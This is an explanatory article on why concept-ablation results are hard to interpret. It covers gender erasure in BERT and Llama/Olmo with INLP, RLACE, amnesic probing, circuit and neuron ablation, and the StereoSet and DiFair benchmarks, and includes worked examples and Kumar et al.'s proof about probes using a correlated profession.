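# Why concept-ablation results on natural language are hard to interpret: gender and other entangled concepts

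## What is concept ablation, and what is it meant to show?

Concept ablation means editing a neural network's internal representation of its input to remove information about one chosen property, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Researchers also call it concept erasure or concept removal. Some use it to keep a system from basing decisions on a sensitive attribute, and others use it to find out what a network bases its decisions on.

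A neural network that processes text starts by turning it into a list of numbers, and all later computation works on those numbers. A network's *representation* of an input at a given layer is the list of numbers it produces there. The list usually has several hundred entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *concept* is any property of the input that people can label, such as the gender or profession of a person in a text, the part of speech of a word, or the shape of an object in a picture. Concept ablation changes the representation of a text while leaving the text itself unchanged.

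### A classifier for biographies

Much of the research on gender uses one dataset, introduced in *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It contains 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and covers 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 people) to rapper (1,406). Each biography opens with a sentence that states the occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest, which in this made-up example mentions a degree from Lehigh University and experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. They inferred a binary gender label from the pronouns and acknowledged that this is a simplification. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) counts 53.7% of the biographies as men's. That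 paper and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) both treat the dataset as a standard benchmark, with gender as the concept to remove and profession as the *main task*, the prediction that should survive.

One practical reason to remove gender is that classifiers can perform differently for men and women. A simple classifier based on which words occur in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test data but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it identified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession contains. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Ms", which narrowed the gaps but did not close them. A new classifier could still guess gender from the remaining words better than chance. This is why researchers are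 interested in removing gender from the representation instead, which doesn't require listing the words that reveal it.

Suppose the system consists of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and a final layer that assigns a profession. BERT turns each biography into a vector x. To test whether x contains information about gender, we train a second classifier, a *probe*, on pairs of vectors and gender labels. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of x and predicts one gender if the result is above a threshold and the other if it is below. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) reports that such a probe is right for 99.3% of the biographies, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender.

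That figure shows that gender can be decoded from the vectors, but not that the final layer uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

### Two reasons to remove a concept

Ablation can be used to stop a classifier from relying on gender, since a classifier cannot use gender if it sees only a representation that contains nothing about it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) made this goal testable in *Null It Out*. They call a set of vectors *linearly guarded* for a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than by always guessing the most common value. To build a fair classifier, they train the whole network to predict professions, insert an edit between the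 encoder and the last layer to make the vectors linearly guarded for gender, and retrain only the last layer on the edited vectors.

The other use of ablation is to test whether a model relies on a property for a task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the property from the representation and measuring how the model's performance changes. Performance should fall if the model relies on the property. If it barely changes, they argue, the property contributes little to how the model does the task. For the biographies, the test would be to remove gender, leave the rest of the system as it was, and see whether its profession predictions get worse.

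Their own experiments were on grammar. Given a full sentence, BERT reproduced the right word 94.1% of the time. After the researchers removed coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb, conjunction and so on), accuracy fell to 61.9%. A probe could also find where phrases begin, with 85.1% accuracy against a baseline of 59.3%, yet removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much word prediction worsened when the property was removed. This is evidence against treating probe accuracy as a sign that a model uses a property.

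A drop alone proves little, because any damage to a representation can hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls. They removed the same number of directions at random, which in the part-of-speech case brought accuracy down only to 89.7%. They also gave the correct part-of-speech labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer, and accuracy recovered to 97.3%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, restate the whole logic as four checks:

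1. The representation contains the property.
2. Performance falls after its removal.
3. It falls further than after an equally large random removal.
4. It comes back when the model gets the property back.

In a repeat of the experiment on three grammatical properties with the original removal method, two failed the third check because random removal did more damage than targeted removal. For syntactic dependency labels, accuracy was 8.7% after targeted removal and 4.7% after random removal. In those two cases, the drop after targeted removal is not evidence that BERT uses the property.

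Researchers still use ablation as a diagnostic. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how models keep track of objects moved in and out of boxes. The researchers used a probe to find a signal marking an object as removed, projected that signal out one layer at a time, and let the model continue its text. They concluded that the signal affects the model's behaviour only at the word for the object, not at the label of the box.

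Someone who uses ablation to make a classifier fair has to worry about whether a component trained afterwards could recover gender. Using ablation to interpret a network raises the narrower question of whether the model uses the property as it stands, without further training, as Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) stress in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*

### Iterative nullspace projection

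Both of the 2020 papers use iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove a concept. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues had projected gender out of word vectors along directions derived from hand-picked pairs such as "he" and "she". INLP instead finds its directions from labelled data. For a concept with two values, it works as follows.

1. Train a linear probe to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights form a vector; scale that vector to length 1 and call it w.
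2. Compute the matrix P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and replace every x by Px = x − (wᵀx)w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors.
4. Repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the more common gender.

The number wᵀx measures how far x extends in the direction w, and step 2 subtracts exactly that much. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then wᵀx = 2 and Px = (2, 1) − 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The old probe now gives 0.6 · 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.6 = 0. It gives 0 for every other biography too, so its output no longer distinguishes between them. The set of vectors for which a probe gives zero is its nullspace, which gives the method its name. Px is the closest point to x in that nullspace.

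One round is rarely enough, because gender is encoded along many directions and a new probe can pick up what the first one left. Each new direction is at right angles to all earlier ones, so n rounds amount to a single projection, P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ, which removes n dimensions from the vectors. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 probes in succession on BERT's vectors. They trained each probe only on people from one randomly chosen profession, because gender can be unpredictable over the whole dataset but still predictable among nurses alone.

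The edit lowered profession accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. It also roughly halved the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession, from 0.184 to 0.095. According to the paper, the protection holds only against linear classifiers. Another weakness, identified later, is that when gender and profession correlate in the data, the probe can pick up features of profession, which INLP then removes as well.

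### RLACE: removal as a game

Ravfogel and colleagues returned in 2022 with a method that goes after the same goal more directly. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, or RLACE, sets up a contest between a classifier with weights θ, which tries to predict the concept, and a projection P, which tries to stop it:

min over θ, max over P:  Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

Here xₙ is the vector of the nth biography, yₙ is its gender label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to make the total loss small, while adjusting the projection to make it large. The projection can delete only a fixed number k of directions. The researcher picks k, ideally the smallest value that works, because deleting each direction may also remove other information.

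INLP optimizes only the classifier's side of this game. In each round, it finds the best classifier and deletes the direction that classifier used. But the best direction for predicting a concept is generally not the best one to delete. This can be proved for linear regression, where INLP first deletes the best predictor's direction, but the optimal choice is the direction of the covariance between the vectors and the labels. Deleting that single direction leaves a linear regression unable to predict the labels from the vectors.

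No such formula is available for classification, so RLACE searches for a projection by alternating between a small step that improves the classifier and a small step that improves the projection. The set of projections is hard to search because a blend of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE instead searches a larger set that includes the blends, which is why "relaxed" is in its name.

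The 2022 paper compares the two methods on the biographies, using BERT's vectors compressed to 300 dimensions:

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy (linear probe) | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

RLACE had to remove only one direction to reduce the linear probe to guessing, while INLP had to remove about a hundred. RLACE could also remove a hundred directions and lose less than two points on profession prediction, so the number of removed dimensions does not by itself explain INLP's loss on that task. Which directions are removed evidently matters a great deal. Removing one direction with RLACE reduced unequal treatment of men and women only from 0.145 to 0.109, even though the probe could then only guess. The authors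 write that the link between the two measures "is not clear cut".

Both are early methods. In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) groups them with LEACE, a 2023 method he calls the state of the art for linear erasure, and describes non-linear erasure as an open challenge. But Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning LEACE or the other more precise alternative they tested.

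### What a convincing result has to show

Whatever the method, a claim to have learned something by ablating gender depends on three conditions: gender must be gone, the other concepts must be intact, and the change in the model's behaviour must result from the loss of gender and not from something else. Canby and colleagues call the first two *completeness* and *selectivity*, and argue that no conclusion about what a model uses is safe without both. Either is trivial to achieve alone. Replacing every vector with the same constant removes gender completely, as Saillenfest notes, but also removes everything else. Leaving the vectors unchanged keeps the other concepts intact but doesn't remove gender.

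Each of the three is hard to establish in natural text because the concepts in it are *entangled*, meaning that they cannot be cleanly separated. Checking completeness requires knowing which features should be removed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, define these precisely as the features that would change if the concept, and with it the text, were changed. But nobody can make that change to a real biography. We can easily swap "she" for "he", but we can only guess whether Nancy Lee, had she been a man, would have chosen the same speciality, described her work the same way or become a nurse. Without that comparison text, there is no correct vector to check the edited one against. We can only test whether probes still find gender, and a probe may fail because gender has taken a form it cannot detect. *Testing Concept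 Ablation Algorithms*, a project page describing work that grew out of research at Brown University, says it is "nearly impossible" to prove that a concept like gender has been removed and not merely hidden.

Selectivity has a different problem, which is that researchers can check only the concepts that someone has labelled. The biographies have labels for profession but not for seniority, tone or field of specialisation. Even for profession, the right score is unclear. When INLP lowers profession accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%, it may have damaged the representation of profession. But the classifier may also have gained those points by guessing "nurse" for women, in which case a successful removal should lose them. An engineer would tend to read the drop as a loss of performance and an interpretability researcher as a finding, and the accuracy figures alone are not evidence for one reading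 over the other.

That ambiguity carries over to the third requirement. A drop in performance may come from a correlated property that was removed along with gender. The absence of a drop is also inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues caution, redundant representations or other pathways through the network can preserve the behaviour. The controls in amnesic probing are of limited help here. Removing random directions shows how much harm a removal of that size does, but not which other properties were removed with the gender directions. Restoring the gender labels doesn't settle the question either because, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, the edit may have removed unrelated properties, and the model may use the restored labels to compensate. This is a real possibility with biographies. As long as some professions are mostly female and others mostly male, a gender label will help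 a retrained layer guess the profession, whether or not the original network used gender.

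## In what ways is gender entangled with other concepts?

Gender can be entangled with another concept in the data, in the meaning of words, or inside the network. In the biographies, most nurses are women, so gender is correlated with profession. People also usually use the word "gender" for both the meaning of "sister", a female relative, and the mere association of "nurse" with women. A network may use the same internal parts to connect both words to "she". Any of these links can make an ablation of gender affect something else, but the reasons differ, and better data can help more with some than with others.

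### Correlations in the data

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that almost every occupation in their dataset of biographies has more people of one gender than of the other. Ablating gender may therefore also remove features of occupation and lower an occupation classifier's accuracy, even if the classifier never used gender.

Some occupation classifiers use gendered words. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped gendered words, such as "he" with "she" and "Mr" with "Ms". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of people with a simple classifier based on which words occur, and for 12.2% with one based on averaged word vectors.

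Selecting equal numbers of men and women from each occupation removes the correlation between gender and occupation, but other words in a biography can still indicate gender. The same researchers tested this after deleting names, pronouns and titles. They kept the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies per gender and drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each, so guessing gender from occupation alone would be right 50% of the time. A classifier that used the remaining words was right for 65.5% of people, and a neural network for 68.2%. The network relied most on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother". The researchers suggest that men and women may present themselves differently, or may specialise in different areas of the same occupation.

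Balancing the sample breaks the link between gender and occupation labels, but not gender's links with unlabelled properties, such as a surgeon's speciality. Some of these links are hard to anticipate. In *DiFair*, Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023) had language models fill in a gendered word in sentences that gave no clue to anyone's gender, and varied the dates in those sentences. For most of the models, earlier dates skewed the predictions more strongly towards one gender. Balancing the biographies also doesn't change the associations that the encoder, BERT, learned from other text.

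### What counts as gender

Even with perfectly balanced data, researchers would have to decide what they mean by gender. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes factual from stereotypical gender. Factual gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "sister". Stereotypical gender is an association that can change with time and place, such as "nurse" with women or "pilot" with men. Names are a borderline case, because a name like Mary usually belongs to a woman, but only by convention. Veloso and Schütze follow earlier work in counting names as factual, and acknowledge that this can be inaccurate.

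The labels that guide an ablation don't usually reflect these distinctions. In the biographies, the label depends only on the pronouns. A probe trained on it can use "she", "Nancy", "husband" or "nurse", in whichever mixture predicts it best. After the ablation, the model may have lost the stereotype about nurses, the knowledge that sisters are female, or both. A developer who wants job applicants to be treated fairly would welcome losing the stereotype, but losing the knowledge could make the model write "my sister lost his keys". If a paper reports only that gender is gone, readers can't tell which of the two the model lost.

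Better training data cannot separate gender from the meaning of words like "sister". Making "sister" independent of gender would require text in which half of all sisters are men, and a model trained on that text would not learn what the word means in English. Researchers can, however, write separate test questions for factual and stereotypical gender, which at least shows which of the two an ablation has damaged.

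### Shared parts of the network

A network can also link concepts that differ in meaning and don't correlate in the test data. It may have a single internal signal for "female" that both "sister" and "nurse" activate. Or it may have separate signals that overlap because of *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

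Suppose factual gender lies along the direction f = (1, 0) and stereotypical gender along s = (0.6, 0.8). The vector for "sister" is x = (1, 0), which is purely factual. Projecting out s to remove the stereotype gives (1, 0) − 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), which keeps only 64% of the factual signal along f. If s were perpendicular to f, the ablation would leave x unchanged.

A more careful edit could in principle remove one signal and spare the other if the two are in superposition, but not if both concepts share a single signal. In both cases, the ablation has side effects even on a perfectly balanced test set, because the overlap is in the trained weights. Training a new network on different data might reduce the overlap, and some researchers test this by training models with set degrees of entanglement.

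### Twenty types of prompt

Veloso and Schütze built a benchmark, GKnow, to examine whether language models use the same parts for factual and stereotypical gender. Each prompt mentions a person and stops just before a gendered word. A model might have to continue "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she", for instance. The prompts vary both the clue and the kind of word that the model has to predict:

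| Word to predict | Clue: pronoun | Clue: gender word | Clue: name | Clue: factually gendered noun | Clue: stereotyped term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | – | woman → she | Mary → she | sister → she | nurse → she |
| Gender word | she → female | – | Mary → female | sister → female | nurse → female |
| Name | her → Mary | woman → Mary | – | sister → Mary | nurse → Mary |
| Factually gendered noun | she → mother | woman → sister | Mary → mother | – | nurse → mother |
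| Stereotyped term | she → nurse | woman → nurse | Mary → nurse | sister → nurse | – |

Eight of the twenty types count as stereotypical because they involve a stereotyped term, either as the clue or as the answer. The other twelve count as factual. The stereotyped terms are 40 occupations and 62 adjectives, such as "nurturing" for women and "assertive" for men. The researchers used 6,992 of the full benchmark's 91,490 prompts.

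They tested two open language models that are small by current standards, Llama-3.1-8B (about eight billion parameters) and Olmo-7B (about seven billion). The main analysis covers only the top two rows, where the model predicts a pronoun or a gender word. In the other rows, the expected answer had an average probability of at most about 0.2%, which leaves little to analyse.

### Circuits for facts and stereotypes

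A *circuit* is a part of a network that can do a particular task more or less on its own. It consists of some of the network's components and the connections between them. Veloso and Schütze looked for one circuit per type of prompt:

1. They paired each prompt with a counterpart about someone of the other gender.
2. For each connection, they estimated how much the answer would change if the connection carried the signal from the counterpart instead.
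3. They kept the connections with the highest scores, adding 10,000 at a time, until these alone reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance on the task.

Step 2 uses a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It scores the connection from component u to component v as follows:

score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ

Here z is the original prompt in vector form, z′ is its counterpart, and zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u for z and z′. The derivative measures how strongly the loss L responds to a change at v, and the formula averages it over m = 5 points from the counterpart to the original. A connection gets a high score if both its signal depends on the person's gender and the answer depends on that signal. A circuit of 10,000 connections contains less than 1% of the total in these models, and one of 100,000 contains less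 than 7%.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. In Llama, the circuits that predict a gender word from "sister" and from "nurse" overlap by 42%, and those that predict a pronoun overlap by 46%. But the circuits that predict a pronoun and a gender word from a stereotyped term such as "nurse" overlap by only 11%. Olmo shows the same pattern, with overlaps of 39%, 42% and 23%. The circuits seem to depend more on the kind of word the model has to produce than on whether the clue is a fact or a stereotype.

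The next test was to have one circuit do another's task, with the rest of the network ablated. The share of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers is its *faithfulness*. For Llama's predictions of gender words, the results were:

| Circuit found with | On pronoun prompts | On name prompts | On factual-noun prompts | On stereotype prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun prompts | 91% | 82% | 48% | 42% |
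| Name prompts | 82% | 88% | 55% | 49% |
| Factual-noun prompts | 98% | 92% | 81% | 71% |
| Stereotype prompts | 100% | 93% | 83% | 80% |

The stereotype circuit recovered all of the performance on pronoun prompts, where the model has to get from "she" to "female", and did better than the circuit found with those prompts. Veloso and Schütze note that this is possible because faithfulness measures only how well a circuit reproduces the expected behaviour on a task. They conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are "severely entangled" at the circuit level.

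The table also shows that the stereotype circuit handles every factual task, while the pronoun circuit recovers only 42% of the performance on stereotypes. The stereotype circuit may contain the parts that handle facts, plus others. That would also explain why the two circuits overlap by only 8% despite the stereotype circuit's perfect score on the pronoun task. If a circuit of 10,000 connections lay wholly inside one of 125,000, the overlap would be exactly 8%.

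In Olmo, the stereotype circuit also recovered everything on pronoun prompts. This is weaker evidence, because even the circuits for predicting pronouns recovered 84% to 87% there, so Olmo's circuits are less specialised.

The choice of counterparts may have raised some of these numbers. For a prompt about a nurse, the counterpart mentions an explicitly male person. The search therefore finds the parts of the model that distinguish "nurse" from "man", which can include parts that process the factual gender of "man". A circuit can also be sufficient for a task without being necessary, since the model may have other ways to reach the answer. Testing whether the circuit is necessary requires removing it.

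### Switching off neurons

Many debiasing studies ablate single neurons. A neuron here is a unit in one of the network's feed-forward layers that outputs one number, its activation. Ablating a neuron usually means setting that number to zero whatever the input. Llama has several hundred thousand neurons, so the studies must first find the relevant ones.

Veloso and Schütze again scored neurons with integrated gradients. They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how much each step affected the probability of the expected answer. They used prompts that go from a stereotyped term to a gender word, because someone who wants to remove a stereotype would choose neurons that way. Then they zeroed the 10 or 50 neurons with the highest scores.

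To measure the effect, they compared three answers to each prompt: the expected one, the one of the opposite gender, and a neutral one ("they" or "person"). The probabilities of the three add up to 100%. With 50 neurons zeroed, they changed like this:

| Prompts and answer | Llama before | Llama after | Olmo before | Olmo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical: stereotyped answer | 67.7% | 47.0% | 63.7% | 56.3% |
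| Stereotypical: opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% | 26.6% | 31.1% |
| Stereotypical: neutral | 3.4% | 29.2% | 9.7% | 12.6%* |
| Factual: correct answer | 91.5% | 79.9% | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| Factual: opposite gender | 7.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| Factual: neutral | 1.3% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

*Not statistically significant.

The ablation weakened the stereotype but also made both models worse at factual gender. Before the ablation, Llama chose the correct answer for every factual prompt. Afterwards it chose a wrong one about a tenth of the time, and roughly half of those wrong answers were the opposite gender, such as "he" for a sister. In Olmo, zeroing the first 10 neurons had already brought the stereotyped answer down to 56.3%. Zeroing another 40 left that figure unchanged and lowered the correct answer on factual prompts from 85.5% to 82.8%.

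Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed the probability of the expected answer by no more than 0.02 points, so the damage depends on which neurons are zeroed. This is a fairly easy test to pass, though, because most neurons in a large network matter little for any given prompt. A harder test would be to zero neurons that are just as important for an unrelated task.

In a more informative test, the researchers excluded all neurons that had also come up for factual prompts and zeroed only those specific to stereotypes. Zeroing 50 of these changed the stereotyped answer from 67.7% to 68.0% and flipped no predictions. The effect on stereotypes evidently came from neurons that are also used for facts. The remaining neurons may simply have been less important overall, but they do not offer a way to remove the stereotype without also affecting facts.

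As with the circuits, which neurons matter most depends more on the answer than on the clue. Of the 100 neurons that mattered most in Llama for getting from "nurse" to "female", 57 were also in the top 100 for getting from "sister" to "female", but only 9 were in the top 100 for getting from "nurse" to "she". Some of the important neurons may just make words like "female" more likely, whatever the clue. Zeroing such a neuron would suppress the word but leave the association between nurses and women in place elsewhere in the network.

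In a smaller experiment, the researchers zeroed five neurons in Olmo and looked at the ten most likely next words for prompts that call for a pronoun after a stereotyped term. Personal pronouns among these words fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. Ablation can therefore reduce stereotyped pronouns by making the model less likely to produce pronouns at all.

### How a stereotype benchmark scores the damage

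The stereotypical prompts cannot show the harm to factual gender, because none of them has a factually correct answer. If Veloso and Schütze had used only these prompts, their result for Llama would have looked like a success, since the stereotyped answer lost more than 20 points and the neutral answer gained nearly 26.

The same gap exists in StereoSet, a widely used benchmark that *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) builds on and calls foundational. For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) had crowdworkers in the United States write sentences about gender, profession, race and religion, each with three possible completions. One example is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated).

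The stereotype score ss is the percentage of cases in which a model finds the stereotype likelier than the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50, meaning no overall preference. A model that chose at random would also get 50, so there is a second score, lms, for how often the model prefers a meaningful completion to the unrelated one. The two combine into

icat = lms · min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

For example, a model with lms = 90 and ss = 60 gets 90 · 40 / 50 = 72. If an ablation lowers lms to 88 and brings ss to 52, the result is 88 · 48 / 50 ≈ 84.5, a clear improvement. The lms score penalizes a model that no longer makes sense, but rejecting "fish" doesn't require any information about gender, so a model could lose the information that sisters are female and in principle still score 100.

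Zakizadeh and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that a model can reach an ss of 50 by being strongly stereotyped in half the cases and strongly anti-stereotyped in the other half. Their benchmark, DiFair, tests facts and neutrality separately. It has 1,522 gender-neutral sentences, in which a fair model should favour neither gender, and 984 gender-specific ones, in which another word determines the gender. For each sentence, they take the likeliest masculine and the likeliest feminine word for the blank and measure the gap between their probabilities. The score is the average gap for gender-specific sentences and 1 minus the average gap for neutral ones. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

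They tested other debiasing methods and found the same trade-off as GKnow. Auto-Debias, which retrains a model so that its word probabilities differ less between genders, raised BERT's neutrality score from 63.9 to 91.8. But the gender-specific score fell from 58.0 to 13.9, and the overall score fell from 60.8 to 24.2. A human annotator scored 93.9 overall. A method based on projection changed each of BERT's three scores by no more than four points, so it did less damage but barely improved neutrality.

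Because DiFair's gap is an absolute difference, a model that confidently fills in the wrong gender scores as well as one that confidently fills in the right gender. GKnow avoids this by specifying the correct answer.

Veloso and Schütze ran their neuron ablation on both older benchmarks. Llama and Olmo predict the next word from what comes before, so only sentences with the blank at the end were usable. That left 104 gender items from StereoSet, and 63 neutral and 49 gender-specific sentences from DiFair. With 50 neurons zeroed, the results were:

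| Benchmark and measure | Llama before | Llama after | Olmo before | Olmo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: stereotype | 65.3% | 62.6%* | 65.6% | 61.4% |
| StereoSet: anti-stereotype | 26.3% | 27.6%* | 26.6% | 29.0%* |
| StereoSet: unrelated | 8.5% | 9.8%* | 7.8% | 9.6%* |
| DiFair: gap on neutral sentences | 6.5 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| DiFair: gap on gender-specific sentences | 45.6 | 15.3 | 48.3 | 26.7 |

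*Not statistically significant.

On StereoSet, only the drop in Olmo's stereotyped answers was significant. Small changes are hard to detect with 104 items, so the lack of significance in the other results isn't good evidence that the ablation had no effect. The scores did move in the direction that counts as better on StereoSet. GKnow's own test sets aren't large either. The percentages in the paper are consistent with 80 stereotypical and 182 factual prompts.

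The DiFair results are clearer. In Llama, the gap shrank by about two thirds on both neutral and gender-specific sentences. In Olmo, it shrank by about half on neutral sentences and a little under half on gender-specific ones. The ablation weakened gender as a whole, by roughly the same proportion in both kinds of sentence, rather than only where the model had no grounds for a preference. It would have looked like a good debiasing method if it had been judged by the neutral sentences alone.

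It is uncertain how much of this comes from lost information about gender. Veloso and Schütze warn that setting activations to zero can create a combination that never occurred in training, and the network's later layers may then malfunction for reasons unrelated to gender. Replacing each activation with its average has the same problem, and it gave quite different results. In Llama, the correct answer on factual prompts fell only to 88.2%, compared with 79.9% after zeroing. In Olmo, it fell to 57.5%, compared with 82.8% after zeroing. Both methods reduced performance on factual gender in both models, which supports the case for shared neurons, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the method.

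## Why does removing gender also remove what correlates with it?

INLP deletes the direction its probe uses to predict gender, and the probe will use any feature that helps. In the biographies, most nurses are women, so a probe that uses signs of nursing predicts gender better than one that ignores them.

Kumar and colleagues proved in 2022 that a probe can use profession to predict gender even when it could get every label right from gender features alone. They also proved that INLP damages the representation of profession as a result.

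### Why the probe uses profession

The proof is about *max-margin* probes. When two groups can be separated, many boundaries usually separate them. A max-margin probe uses the boundary that is farthest from its nearest example. That distance is the margin, and the examples at that distance are the margin points.

Kumar and colleagues write the representation as z = [zₘ, z_g]. Here z_g contains the features that would change if the person's gender changed, and zₘ contains the features for the main task, profession. They make three assumptions:

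1. The representation is *disentangled*: each entry of the vector belongs to profession or to gender, and none mixes the two.
2. Gender features are fully predictive: a linear classifier that sees only z_g can get everyone's gender right.
3. Take the best probe that uses only z_g, the "clean" probe. Among its margin points, a linear classifier that sees only profession features could also tell the genders apart.

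The first two assumptions make the probe's task as easy as possible. The third adds a correlation between gender and profession, but only for the few people nearest the boundary. It holds, for example, if the borderline women are all nurses and the borderline men are all surgeons, whatever the pattern among everyone else. According to the lemma, the max-margin probe under these assumptions has the form w_g·z_g + wₘ·zₘ with wₘ ≠ 0, so it puts some weight on profession.

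This happens even in an example with six people, each described by two coordinates. The first is profession (positive for nurses, negative for surgeons) and the second is gender (positive for women, negative for men).

| Person | Vector | Distance from the clean probe's boundary | Distance from the tilted probe's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse A | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female nurse B | (1, 3) | 3 | 2.83 |
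| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Male surgeon A | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male surgeon B | (−1, −3) | 3 | 2.83 |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 |

The clean probe uses only the second coordinate and classifies gender correctly for all six points, with a margin of 1. The tilted probe uses the direction (1, 1)/√2, which weights profession and gender equally. It also classifies all six correctly, but its margin is 1.41, so max-margin training selects it. No probe can have a larger margin, because the boundary has to pass between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are 2.83 apart.

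The general proof starts from the clean probe and tilts it slightly towards profession. If the tilt is an angle θ, the distance of a margin point from the boundary changes from m to

m · cos θ + b · sin θ

where b measures how strongly the person's profession features point to the correct gender. Assumption 3 guarantees that b is positive for every margin point. For a small angle, cos θ hardly drops below 1 while sin θ grows in proportion to the angle, so the gain outweighs the loss. In the example, a tilt of 10 degrees already raises the margin from 1 to 0.98 + 0.17, or about 1.16. People further from the boundary may move closer to it, but they have distance to spare, so a small enough tilt does no harm.

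The outcome depends on very few people. If we add a female surgeon at (−1, 1) and a male nurse at (1, −1), the clean probe becomes best again and stays best however many more copies of female nurse B we add. A strong overall correlation is therefore not enough to make a max-margin probe use profession if gender features alone suffice. Kumar and colleagues prove that when gender is a single number, as it is here, the probe uses profession if and only if assumption 3 holds. For gender features with more dimensions, they prove only that assumption 3 is sufficient.

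### What INLP does with such a probe

INLP now projects out the tilted direction. This moves a person from (p, g) to ((p − g)/2, (g − p)/2), so both coordinates become mixtures of profession and gender. Suppose a profession classifier uses the first coordinate to predict "nurse" if it is positive and "surgeon" if it is negative. Before the projection, it classified all six people correctly without using gender.

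| Person | Before | After | Profession classifier after the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | undecided |
| Female nurse B | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | wrong |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | right |
| Male surgeon A | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | undecided |
| Male surgeon B | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) | wrong |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | right |

The classifier now labels two people correctly and two incorrectly, and gives no label to the other two. It labels women only as surgeons and men only as nurses. The edit was supposed to remove gender, but it has made a previously fair classifier depend on it. For example, female nurse B and the male nurse had the same profession feature, yet they now get different results because of their gender.

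After the projection, female nurse A and male surgeon A are at the same point, so no later classifier can tell them apart. Even a linear profession classifier retrained on the projected vectors can get at most four of the six people right. All six now lie on one line, and a new probe can still use their positions along it to tell most of the women from the men. A second round of INLP therefore deletes that direction too, which leaves everyone at (0, 0).

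Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers the general case in two parts, the first of which describes the damage done by the first projection. If the probe uses both gender and profession features, the projection mixes them, and no later projection can undo the mixing because projections are not invertible. If the probe uses only profession features, the projection damages profession and leaves gender untouched. Kumar and colleagues consider this second case very unlikely under their assumptions, because a probe using only profession features would have to predict everyone's gender with a larger margin than any probe that uses gender features.

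According to the second part of the theorem, each projection shortens the vectors if they still extend in the direction it removes, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed 779 projections to remove syntactic dependency labels from BERT with INLP, and the vectors of BERT's standard version have only 768 entries. That helps explain why word prediction collapsed in their experiment whether the directions were targeted or random.

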